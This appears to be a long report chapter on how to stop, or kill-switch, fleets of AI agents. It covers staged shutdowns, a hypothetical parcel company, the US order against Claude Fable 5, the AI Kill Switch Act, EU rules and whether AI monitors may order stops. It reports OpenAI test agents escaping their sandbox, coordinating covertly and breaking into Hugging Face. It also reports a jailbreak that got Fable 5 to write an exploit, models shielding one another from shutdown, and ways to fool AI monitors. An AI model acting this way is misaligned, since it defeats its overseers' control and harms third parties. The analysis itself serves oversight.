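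Identifiers can prevent repeated operations just as they prevent repeated stop orders, but they work less well when the AI model supplies them. In a pilot by Trofimov and Novikov with 17 episodes and one model, the model tended to invent a new identifier for the same operation. They also considered recognising repeats by their content. In about half of the harmful recoveries they studied, this would have caught all the harmful changes, but in 30 episodes it would have blocked changes that the task required. The parcel company would have the same problem, because two legitimate fees for the same depot on the same day can look identical. A safer design has the software around the model assign the identifier when a task begins and keep it if another agent takes over.

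### A safe state for each function

For some functions the right thing to do after a stop is nothing. For others, someone or something has to take over. Lu's rule is that if a service must continue, a trusted replacement takes over before the agent stops. The company therefore has to decide in advance what each function should do when its agent disappears:

- Payments: the gateway refuses new ones, and staff can approve urgent fees by hand.
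- Deliveries: existing bookings stand, and drivers finish the routes already on their phones.
- Customer emails: an automatic reply gives a telephone number.
- Customs: the broker holds anything incomplete and calls a named employee.
- Cold storage: a simple thermostat holds a fixed temperature, whatever the agent last asked for.

None of these should depend on an agent, since every agent will have stopped. The thermostat should work even if the depot loses its network connection.

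A state that is safe for the company may not be safe for others. Holding an incomplete customs filing protects the company from submitting false information, but it could delay someone's medicine or run up storage charges. The company also has to be able to tolerate these states when nobody has ordered a stop, because if it uses heartbeats, a network fault could put the whole fleet into them within about 40 seconds.

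### The parcel company at 14:00

Suppose the company has the items in the table open when the stop begins. In the staged version, the company first cancels scheduled jobs and blocks new payments and new agents. Workers then have 30 seconds to finish half-done rebookings and record what remains before the supervisors shut the workers down.

| Open at 14:00 | After an immediate halt | After a staged stop |
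|---|---|---|
| 12 parcels whose old van a worker has cancelled without booking a new one | All 12 have no van, and their records still show the old one | Workers book vans for 10, and staff get a list of the other 2 |
| 28 failed deliveries that no worker has begun to rebook | They wait in the queue | They wait in the queue |
| 6 depot fees ready to send | They never leave | The gateway refuses them |
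| 9 fees sent to the bank, with no answer yet | Staff must ask the bank about each one | Staff must ask the bank about each one |
| 5 complete customs forms with the broker | The broker files them, and nobody at the company is ready for the cleared parcels | The broker files them and knows whom to call |
| 3 customs forms for which the broker's agent needs more information | Its questions go unanswered until someone notices | The broker holds the forms, and an employee answers by telephone |
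| A job that will email 400 customers at 06:00 | It sends out-of-date delivery times | The company has cancelled it |

The staged stop helps most with work that is still inside the company. It does not help with the nine payments at the bank, and its only benefit for the five complete customs forms is that the broker gets a message explaining what has happened. The company could also have sent that message after an immediate halt, if somebody had prepared it and kept the broker's telephone number outside the agents' systems.

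After an immediate halt, the 12 parcels without a van are easy to overlook because their records look normal. The company can find them by comparing its records with the van firm's, but it has to know to do this. After a staged stop, staff already have a list of the two that remain.

### Rehearsing the stop and the restart

A rehearsal is the most direct way to find dependencies that no map shows. The company could close region 7 on a quiet morning, with staff standing by, and see who calls. AWS divides its services into small, separate units partly so that engineers can thoroughly test how each one recovers. But a rehearsal in one region can't show what happens when all 12 stop together and every depot calls the same office. Its results also go out of date as soon as the agents start using new services.

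Simulations take fewer resources than real trials but can be falsely reassuring. Before the larger trial of Airlock, Zhan and colleagues' simulator predicted that every run with 32 sites would avoid further harm, but none of the ten runs on real machines did. In the simulator, each site's records reached the central program instantly, whereas in the real test they typically took between half a minute and just over a minute.

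The company should rehearse with the broker as well, because neither firm can see what the other's agents have promised. It should also practise the restart. S3's recovery was long because AWS hadn't attempted a restart at full size for years. Khan's results suggest that some agents will repeat their last step when they resume, so someone should check the bank statement for fees paid twice after region 7 comes back.

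## Who may order a shutdown under present law and practice?

The operations director has given every order so far because the agents belong to her company. But outsiders control things the agents need, such as the model, the machines and the payment accounts, and a court or government may be able to give the company orders. The table shows what each party could stop.

| Who | Where the power comes from | What would stop | What could carry on |
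|---|---|---|---|
| A customer | Control of her own account | The company's dealings with her | All 253 agents |
| The parcel company | Control of its accounts and machines | All 253 agents | The broker's agent |
| The model's developer | Its contract and its control of the servers that run the model | Replies from the model, for the parcel company or for every customer | Scheduled jobs, and agents that switch to another model |
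| A cloud provider | Its contract and its control of the machines | Everything in the company's account, including ordinary programs | Anything on other providers' machines |
| A payment provider | Its contract | Depot fees | Emails and van bookings |
| A court | Jurisdiction over a person or firm | Whatever it orders that person or firm to stop | Agents whose owners are beyond its reach |
| A government | A statute | Whatever the statute covers | Everything else |

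The parcel company needs nobody's permission to stop its own agents. Its internal rules specify which employees may do so, and the supervisors' list of accepted keys should match those rules.

The developer can affect far more agents, since thousands of companies may rent the same model. But an agent doesn't necessarily stop when its model becomes unavailable. When Notion, which makes workplace software, lost access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it moved the custom agents that used Fable 5 to another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, according to Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026). A developer also can't withdraw a model that a customer has downloaded and runs on its own machines.

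Cloud and payment providers usually reserve a contractual right to suspend customers who break their terms or threaten their security. This right doesn't oblige them to act, and a regulator who wanted a cloud provider to cut off the parcel company would need a legal basis for demanding it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) proposes that lawmakers create an emergency power to make such demands. Using that power could also shut down systems unrelated to the agents. If the company ran its payroll in the same cloud account, the payroll would go down too.

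Court orders apply to people and firms. A judge could order the parcel company to shut down its agents or, as with Coreflood, authorise officials to send a stop command. Somebody has to bring the case first, and an order against the customs broker may achieve little if the broker is in another country. A court can also cancel a government's shutdown order.

Perez finds that the United States Congress has enacted no general power to stop AI systems, and that state AI laws instead impose duties of reporting, assessment or disclosure. Officials can still make requests, and in June 2026 OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest, based on voluntary agreements. Anthropic refused a similar request that month, and the government turned to export law.

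### How the US government took Claude Fable 5 offline

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 went to the public, with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards, and it identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

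Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) includes two differing accounts of Friday 12 June. An official said the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. A letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

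Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), it required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and it threatened civil and criminal penalties. The restriction applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

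The government's order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut the models down for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The parcel company could have the same trouble with an order to stop, for example, every agent that handles medicines, if its supervisors had no record of which agents those were.

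#### Was the order lawful?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds cited in the letter. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports if there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

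Mayer Brown, a law firm, considers this use of export law unprecedented. The department appears never to have treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that authority now.

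Under the export rules, giving a foreigner technology inside the United States can count as an export, but only if it amounts to a "release" of that technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt qualifies, since the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The government could reply that a user can extract much of the model's knowledge through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. But the same rules exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though experts can sometimes laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of copying should count for a model and not for object code.

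The military-intelligence regulation is a poor fit as well, because it concerns particular countries and the letter covered Canadians as much as Russians. Writing three days after the letter, Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calling the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. Perez describes the letter as unpublished and its legal basis as unstated, but the text had become public on 16 June.

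Legion LegalTech, a California customer that makes software for lawyers, employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada. It asked a federal court to set the order aside, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential," according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, while the suit was still pending.

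#### What users lost, and how it ended

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. They kept access to the company's other models, so many probably lost only some quality and convenience. The loss was more serious for others, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing both suspended models when it lost access to them. CEPA, a think tank, argues that an order meant to prevent cyberattacks hurt the people who defend against them.

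The letter applied "until further notice" and set no conditions for lifting the ban, so the two sides had to negotiate them. On 26 June Lutnick allowed listed organisations to use Mythos 5 again after determining that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Notion recorded an interruption of 18 days and 19 hours.

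Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company reports that it blocks the technique Amazon found in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to powerful new models, so that officials could test them before a broad release, and to report serious jailbreaks (methods of bypassing safeguards) promptly.

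The justification for the stop is still disputed. In Anthropic's tests, three less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried could write the same exploit demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but the government hasn't published a specific finding that contradicts it, so the decision is hard for outsiders to judge.

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

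### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill now before Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would create a statutory process. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), published by Lieu's office. The details below come from the bill's text on the US House of Representatives' site.

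The Secretary of Homeland Security would give the order, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither would have a veto. Before giving an order, the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred, which means one of the following:

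- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the AI system down
- the system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

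The last of these is broad enough to include a system that changes its own safety restrictions without permission, even if no harm follows. The Secretary's response must be proportionate, however, and could range from suspending one account to stopping the model for everyone.

The bill covers only large developers. To qualify, a company must operate an AI system, or a product that incorporates one, whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. It must also offer the system to others, for example as a hosted service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates' revenue. The Secretary would update these definitions every year. A new laboratory with a powerful model and few customers would not be covered at first.

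The bill wouldn't cover the parcel company either, because the company sells deliveries, but it would probably cover the company's model supplier. The Secretary could order that supplier to stop answering the parcel company's agents, and the supplier would have to tell the company about the order as far as practicable. The company couldn't appeal, because the bill gives that right only to the developer that receives the order.

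#### Appeals and enforcement

A supplier that receives an order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and it must obey in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and no answer counts as a refusal, so the result can come as late as a week after the order. The supplier can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, within 60 days.

The developer would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, which would help investigators, and confirm to the Secretary that it had carried out the order. The Secretary would then have to verify this by audit, inspection or similar means. This is better than accepting the developer's word, for the same reasons that apply to supervisors' reports.

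Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. But the bill doesn't count a violation caused by a technical defect if the developer corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this exception would excuse a developer whose off switch failed in an emergency and stayed broken for four weeks.

The bill has no rules for restarting a service. It doesn't limit how long a shutdown order lasts or require the Secretary to name the conditions for lifting it. After the Fable 5 affair, this seems like a serious omission.

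The bill also probably would not have applied to either of the summer's best-known incidents. The Secretary can act only after an incident, but the order against Fable 5 was preventive. A user who tricks a model into finding vulnerabilities doesn't obviously satisfy any of the four definitions. The attack on Hugging Face looks more like a covered incident, but the OpenAI agents were in a security test, and the bill excludes whatever happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Its definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, so the Secretary could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents broke out. OpenAI could answer that "other structured testing" has no such limit. Congress could easily fix this by excluding only what stays inside the test.

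The bill hasn't become law. In August, Rep. Ted Lieu said Congress needed to pass it this year because of continuing hacks by AI agents (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Congress hadn't enacted any federal regime for stopping AI as of 4 October, when Perez completed his second version.

### Europe's stop button

The US bill concerns an official's power to order a stop. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to enable the people who oversee it to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

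Article 14 requires that a human be able to stop the system, but a human need not trigger every stop. A supervisor program can therefore close a worker automatically after repeated wrong payments, as long as the human overseers can close the worker too. Article 26 adds that the company using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so an employee who needs a manager's permission to press the stop button may not have enough authority.

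These duties don't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month. The earlier date applies to systems the Act lists by use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery. Agents that rebook parcels probably wouldn't be high-risk, but the regional agents probably would be if they also assigned work to drivers based on the drivers' past behaviour.

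The "safe state" remains vague. For a worker halfway through a rebooking, it could be the old booking, a new booking or a note to staff. Perez objects that laws containing such requirements rarely specify the safe state, who may use the button and when, or who is accountable if nobody presses it in time.

### The kill function for trading algorithms

The EU set more exact rules for an older kind of automated system, algorithmic trading. Article 12 of Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", with which they can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues they use. Firms must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Their compliance staff must have direct access to the kill function or be in constant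 contact with someone who does.

The regulation requires the firm to cancel any orders its algorithm has sent that can still be cancelled. For the parcel company, the equivalent would be a way to recall every payment instruction the bank hasn't yet carried out, with a record of which worker sent it. Completed trades stand, as do depot fees already paid. Cancelling orders doesn't prevent the algorithm from sending new ones, so the firm also has to stop or disconnect the program.

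Article 15 requires a trading system to switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and to stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. The parcel company's gateway could apply the same rule to its depot fees, blocking a worker after, say, three identical payments until somebody has looked at them.

Article 12 would be hard to copy for AI agents without first restricting them to services that can cancel orders. A trading firm sends standard orders to a known set of venues, all of which have a cancellation procedure, but an AI agent handling parcels may deal with a van-hire firm it found that morning, which has no such procedure.

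### Perez's case for a law of stopping

Perez argues that a kill switch is mainly an institutional problem. Someone must have both the technical means to stop the system and the authority to use them. There must also be a rule about what evidence justifies a stop and whose knowledge counts in deciding whether it exists.

His simplest example is the red button beside an escalator, which anyone may press. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station, and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes riders passed him without pressing the marked button, although they had both the technical means and the legal authority to stop the escalator. He died ten days later. Giving many people the power to stop a machine can also cause needless stops, which on an escalator may injure riders.

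Escalators are among the easier systems to stop. A chemical plant has to shut down in a particular order, and stopping one part of a railway affects trains elsewhere. Control of AI agents is divided among many parties, activity may continue in one place after it stops in another, and the system may work around the attempt to halt it.

Perez had two language models from different laboratories code some 1,400 incidents, using a protocol fixed in advance, to find out how often harmful AI gets stopped. He retained 1,213 incidents and found no stop in about 80 per cent of them. In cases where a stop would have been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical capacity for physical harms and agentic systems.

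These figures are probably rough. Incident reports may leave out stops that companies made quietly, and a model's assessment of whether a stop would have been possible concerns events that didn't happen. But the division is plausible, and it suggests that a new legal power alone would do little for the parcel company if eight of its agents were on a machine nobody could reach.

Perez also examined 40 laws, guidelines and other instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may run again.

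He proposes a duty to maintain the ability to halt an agentic system at every point where someone could do so. Besides the emergency power over infrastructure, he wants regulators and independent evaluators to have an enforceable right to see the evidence needed to justify a stop. He also wants safeguards for when a stop fails, including fallbacks that don't depend on AI.

The main difficulty with many stopping points is that each of them can also fail in the other direction. Suppose six parties can each stop the parcel company's agents, and each has a 2 per cent chance per year of doing so by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false stop in a year is:

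1 − (1 − 0.02)^6 ≈ 11%

If only the operations director could order a shutdown, the chance of a false stop would be 2 per cent. A second party with that power is still very valuable if the director can't or won't act, so the company and regulators would have to compare the harm from a false stop with the harm from failing to stop the service when needed.

Several stops can also interfere with each other, so Perez is right to treat coordination as part of the legal problem. If the model supplier cuts off the workers at 14:00:05, during the company's 30 seconds of clean-up, the workers can't finish rebooking the vans. Any law that requires the supplier to stop a service should also require it to warn the company first, unless there isn't time.

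### Revoking an agent's legal authority

Closing a program doesn't settle who is responsible for what it did. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that existing protocols can show that someone gave an agent technical permission to act, but not whether that person had the right to give it or who is legally responsible for the agent.

Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would register each AI system as a legal object tied to at least one identified person or company. Each entry would include machine-readable legal instruments, which software would evaluate each time the agent acts. They call revocation "the legal kill switch" because it would end the agent's authority.

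Such a switch could be useful for a chain of agents in which every worker's authority depends on its regional agent's, and every regional agent's on the coordinator's. If the company revoked the coordinator's authority, each worker's next action should fail its legal check, even if the worker had received no message. This resembles Deochake's heartbeats, except that a legal record would replace the recent signature. The bank and the customs broker could also use that record to determine whom to hold responsible for anything that happened before the revocation.

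But the revocation, like that of a badge, would stop a worker only at services that checked the register, and it wouldn't affect unregistered agents. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits. Their open questions include the governance of the register, the threat model and testing in practice.

The company might also be bound by deals an agent makes after the company revokes its authority. When a firm dismisses a human representative, customers in many countries may legally rely on that person's apparent authority until they have reason to know about the dismissal. A court might treat an AI agent similarly. If the agent booked ten vans one minute after the company revoked its authority, and the hire firm hadn't checked the register, the company might still have to pay.

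If agents needed an entry in the register to participate in the economy, an official who could delete entries could stop every registered agent in the country, including those of companies the government disliked. The register would need its own rules on evidence, appeals and restoring an entry. Without them, a deletion could leave a company in the position Anthropic was in on 12 June, when it had received an order that didn't explain how to get it lifted.

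## Should only humans be able to give the command?

Companies, courts and officials hold the stop powers described so far, but a program can hold a signing key as easily as a person can. The parcel company could give a key to its operations director, to a simple rule in the payment gateway, or to an AI model that monitors the workers. A basic human-only requirement would deny a key to the AI model, and a stricter one would also deny a key to the gateway's rule.

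### Four positions

Defenders of a strict human-only rule see a shutdown as an exercise of power over other people, since customers, drivers and trading partners lose something when the parcel company's agents stop. They want the decision made by a person who can explain it and who can be dismissed or sued for it. Howlett's unadopted draft comes closest to this. He places authority and the stop mechanism in a "governance plane" that is open to people with the right credentials, while AI processes "may observe outcomes but act on nothing within it". Lawmakers and owners decide what is permitted, and the machinery carries out their decisions.

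Even this design has automatic steps. When an authority revokes an agent's badge, the vault freezes the agent's payments without waiting for a stop command. Howlett also lets "certified governance modules", presumably software, perform operations in the governance plane on an organisation's authority. The draft clearly excludes AI, but it may not exclude a fixed rule that stops a worker after three identical payments.

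Aylward's draft, also unadopted, explicitly allows both people and fixed rules to give the command. A regional authority can send a signed shutdown command, and the operator can order an authenticated emergency stop. The third source is the kernel, a protected program around the AI model that the agent can't modify. The kernel shuts the agent down automatically if it fails an integrity check, if someone tampers with it, or if it can't reach the authority. The argument for fixed triggers is that people choose them in advance, engineers can test them, colleagues can object to them, and a persuasive email can't change them. But Aylward's triggers cover only the state of the software and its connection, so none of them would shut down an intact worker that keeps paying the same fee.

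An AI monitor could catch that, along with misbehaviour that nobody thought to write a rule against. This is the main argument for letting AI monitors stop other agents, and OpenAI has begun to let them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) describes the monitoring of Astra, its most powerful model at the time. A system of classifiers checks the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stops activity that may be unauthorised. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, the user may then be able to review the action before the task continues. On other routes, such as the interface companies use to connect their own software, the task stops. The parcel company's workers would use that interface, so a false alarm would end the task before anyone had reviewed the action. OpenAI warns that the system may also stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks.

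Each of these stops affects one task. OpenAI still relies on people for the most severe alerts in its own research, but it told two members of Congress that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026).

Finally, agents might have a veto over a stop. A validly signed order can still be disastrous, because someone stole the key or because a distant official doesn't know what the agents are doing. A hospital's agents, for example, might know that a patient depends on them. Aylward gives high-risk agents such a veto alongside the fixed triggers, so the positions can be combined.

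### The case for a human decision

If an AI monitor wrongly stops the parcel company's agents and a customer's medicine spoils, nobody can cross-examine the monitor, and nobody at the company chose that stop. A fixed trigger makes accountability easier to preserve, because an employee approved the rule and can explain it. Howlett requires the issuer of each stop to sign a ledger entry that includes the evidence that triggered it and the transactions it affected. For a fixed trigger, the company could keep the same record and add the name of the employee who approved the rule. For an AI monitor, it could name the person who installed it, but that person might not know why the monitor stopped worker 88 and not worker 89.

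Human accountability can also be nominal. An engineer who approves every request from the monitor within five seconds is formally responsible for those decisions but isn't really making them.

People may know things that aren't in the data. The operations director might remember that region 7 is delivering vaccines this morning, or she could phone the depot and ask. She doesn't have a complete map of the downstream effects either, and there is usually little to find out before stopping a single worker. But ten minutes of phone calls before stopping all 253 agents could prevent serious harm, so this argument is much stronger for large stops than for small ones.

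An AI that holds the stop power is also a target. The monitor has to read what the workers read and write, so a customer could send an email designed to make a harmless worker look dangerous. Attackers can also abuse fixed triggers and deceive people. Someone who can block a network connection could set off Aylward's automatic shutdown for agents that can't reach their authority, and people fall for fake telephone calls. With an AI monitor, though, an attacker may be able to practise on a copy of the same model thousands of times, and a text that works once will probably work for every agent the monitor watches.

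A human-only rule lets a person reject a false alarm, but it doesn't help if an attacker convinces the monitor that a dangerous worker is harmless, because no request reaches that person. Yang's experiments on models that protect each other suggest that the monitor might also fail to request a shutdown without any attacker. The company would do better to catch these cases with a second detector of a different kind, such as a simple count of payments, than to rely on the human-only rule.

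### The cost of waiting for a person

OpenAI's procedure gives some idea of how long a human decision takes. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity as it writes each token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough AI investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects something concerning. Staff then have another 30 minutes to identify a false alarm before they must pause the activity, so a dangerous agent could run for an hour even if everyone follows the procedure.

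In the earlier example, 20 faulty workers together paid €800 in wrong fees per minute, or €48,000 in an hour. Removing people from the decision would save only the second half hour, or €24,000, because detection takes up the first. Faster detection may be expensive, since OpenAI's monitoring already uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

Staff may also be asleep, ill or out of contact. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack says the company is working on a system that will terminate a test if the staff it alerts don't respond within a short time. This is a sensible compromise because staff still make the decision whenever they are available.

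Overloaded staff are a harder problem. Suppose the parcel company's monitor checks 100,000 actions a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand. Staff would need 50 hours a day to examine the 100 false alarms at half an hour each, and they would soon start skimming. If an agent keeps running until someone approves a stop, overload causes missed stops. Under OpenAI's rule, it should instead cause unnecessary pauses, which are usually easier to notice and correct.

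People also make mistakes when they have plenty of time. An authorised engineer took down Amazon's S3 by mistyping a command, and a human-only rule would have let that command through.

### Emergency stops in factories and reactors

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, defines an emergency stop as a function that a single human action starts. This doesn't mean that only humans may stop a machine, because the definition covers only devices like the red button. Under the standard, these devices supplement other protection, such as a light curtain that stops a press automatically when somebody's hand breaks the beam. The button has to be within easy reach of the operator and others who may need it, and only someone physically present can press it. A stop order sent over a network has no such limit on who can give it, so it needs a signature.

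US nuclear regulations go further and require a reactor's protection system to start a shutdown, called a trip, automatically when conditions approach the limits for the fuel. Operators must also be able to trip the reactor by hand, so either the operators or the system can shut it down alone. Many reactors have four sensors for each important measurement and trip when any two readings pass the limit, so a single broken sensor can't cause a trip or prevent one.

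Automatic trips work well for reactors partly because engineers know what to measure, where the limits lie and which state is safe. Nobody can measure an agent's intentions that way. But fixed triggers suit the things that are easy to measure about the parcel company's agents, such as identical payments, spending per hour, missing heartbeats and attempts to use a revoked credential. A monitor's judgement that a worker "seems deceptive" is much less like a pressure reading, so the experience with reactors is weak evidence for letting an AI monitor stop a whole fleet.

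### When an automatic trigger is worth its false alarms

A rough calculation can compare an automatic trigger with a human decision. Let r be the number of real events a year, d the damage per minute, h and m the delays in minutes before a human or a machine stops the agents, f the number of false stops a year that the machine causes, and C the cost of each. With a human in charge, real events cost r·d·h a year. With an automatic trigger they cost r·d·m, but the company also pays f·C for false stops. The trigger is better when:

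r·d·(h − m) > f·C

This example uses invented figures: two real events a year, $5,000 of damage per minute, a human delay of 30 minutes, a machine delay of one minute, and ten false stops a year. The left side is 2 × $5,000 × 29 = $290,000. The table varies the right side and, in one row, the human delay.

| Case (all figures invented) | Value of the faster stop | Cost of false stops | Better choice |
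|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one agent, C = $20,000 | $290,000 | $200,000 | Automatic |
| Stop the whole fleet, C = $400,000 | $290,000 | $4,000,000 | Human |
| Stop the whole fleet, but staff take eight hours | $4,790,000 | $4,000,000 | Automatic |
| Pause the whole fleet briefly, C = $25,000 | $290,000 | $250,000 | Automatic |

With a 30-minute human delay, the trigger breaks even at $29,000 per false stop. If each false stop cost $400,000, the company could tolerate only about one every 17 months.

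The formula assumes that damage accumulates steadily, that the human and the machine both catch every real event, that the human never orders a false stop, and that every stop works. If damage spreads, a faster stop is worth more. For example, if the damage rate starts at $5,000 per minute and doubles every ten minutes, the value of the faster stop rises from $290,000 to about $1 million a year. That still doesn't justify automatic shutdowns of the fleet that cost $400,000 each.

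The table also uses the same damage rate for one agent as for the fleet, which makes the automatic trigger look better than it should. A single faulty agent would probably do less harm, and below about $3,450 per minute the automatic trigger comes out worse in the first row too. A yearly average is a poor guide to rare disasters. If there were even a small chance that the agents would attack another company, the cost could be far larger than any figure in the table.

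The pause in the last row is often the best option. An automatic trigger can suspend the agents within a minute, and a person can then decide whether to terminate them or let them resume. False alarms are much less disruptive because nobody has to rebuild the service. The pause still has to be safe for whatever the agents control, and a paused worker may leave a customer without a van.

A monitor that is allowed to stop any single worker can also stop all 253, one by one, because of a software error or because an attacker has found text that triggers a stop. The company could let the monitor stop, say, five agents an hour and require a person's approval for more. During a real fault, this limit would leave some faulty workers running, so the gateway should still block their payments automatically.

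### What delayed the response to the Hugging Face attack?

The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a useful test of the argument about speed because the company has published a detailed chronology. The dates and times below, given in UTC, come mainly from the technical report and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | Activity or alert | Response |
|---|---|---|
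| 12–26 May | Agents leave messages for each other and reach the internet without permission | An internal team sees some of this in late May |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | Staff link it to a security test and advise that stopping the test isn't required |
| 4–5 July | Agent activity causes an outage, and another alert follows | Staff take the affected service offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
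| 7–8 July | Agents reach the internet again on 8 July | Security tests had resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects and contains the intrusion |
| 16 July | None reported | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert at 12:03 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Evidence links OpenAI's agents to the attack | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and blocks new runs of the test |
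| 21 July | None reported | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Late detection explains part of the delay. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight, so the estimate may be optimistic. If it is right, a human would have had plenty of time to authorise the stop.

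But staff did have warnings before the attack. On 27 June they examined a genuine alert and let the test continue. On 5 July they intervened more forcefully, but the leaders of the response didn't know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating, although a team had seen signs of it in May. Casar (2026), a House Democrat, wrote to OpenAI that after both alerts "evaluations were allowed to continue". That is fair for June, but OpenAI's account implies that in July staff briefly interrupted the evaluations and then restarted them too soon.

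Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that staff wanted to stop the tests but had to wait for permission. If that happened, it was most likely on 19 July, when 5 hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first stops. OpenAI doesn't say how much of that time went to investigation and how much to approval. The delay was only about 1 per cent of the time since the June alert, but during it agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters.

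An automatic stop on 27 June would have ended that test two weeks before the attack. But agents in a hacking test are supposed to do suspicious things, so similar alerts may have been common. OpenAI hasn't published how many of them were harmless, so nobody outside the company can estimate f. OpenAI's present rule, which keeps people in the decision, might have been enough. The June alert was correct, so staff couldn't have shown it was false and would have been expected to pause the test, provided the system rated the alert as severe.

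Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its systems, but it didn't know whom to ask to stop them. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says it detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. OpenAI's public admission came five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record. No rule about who may authorise a shutdown would have helped Hugging Face before it could identify the agents' owner.

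Stopping everything took even longer. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work with the responsible family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still in use and shut it down. A human-only rule wouldn't have prevented this, and neither would an automatic trigger without a complete list of what to stop.

### Should agents be able to veto a stop?

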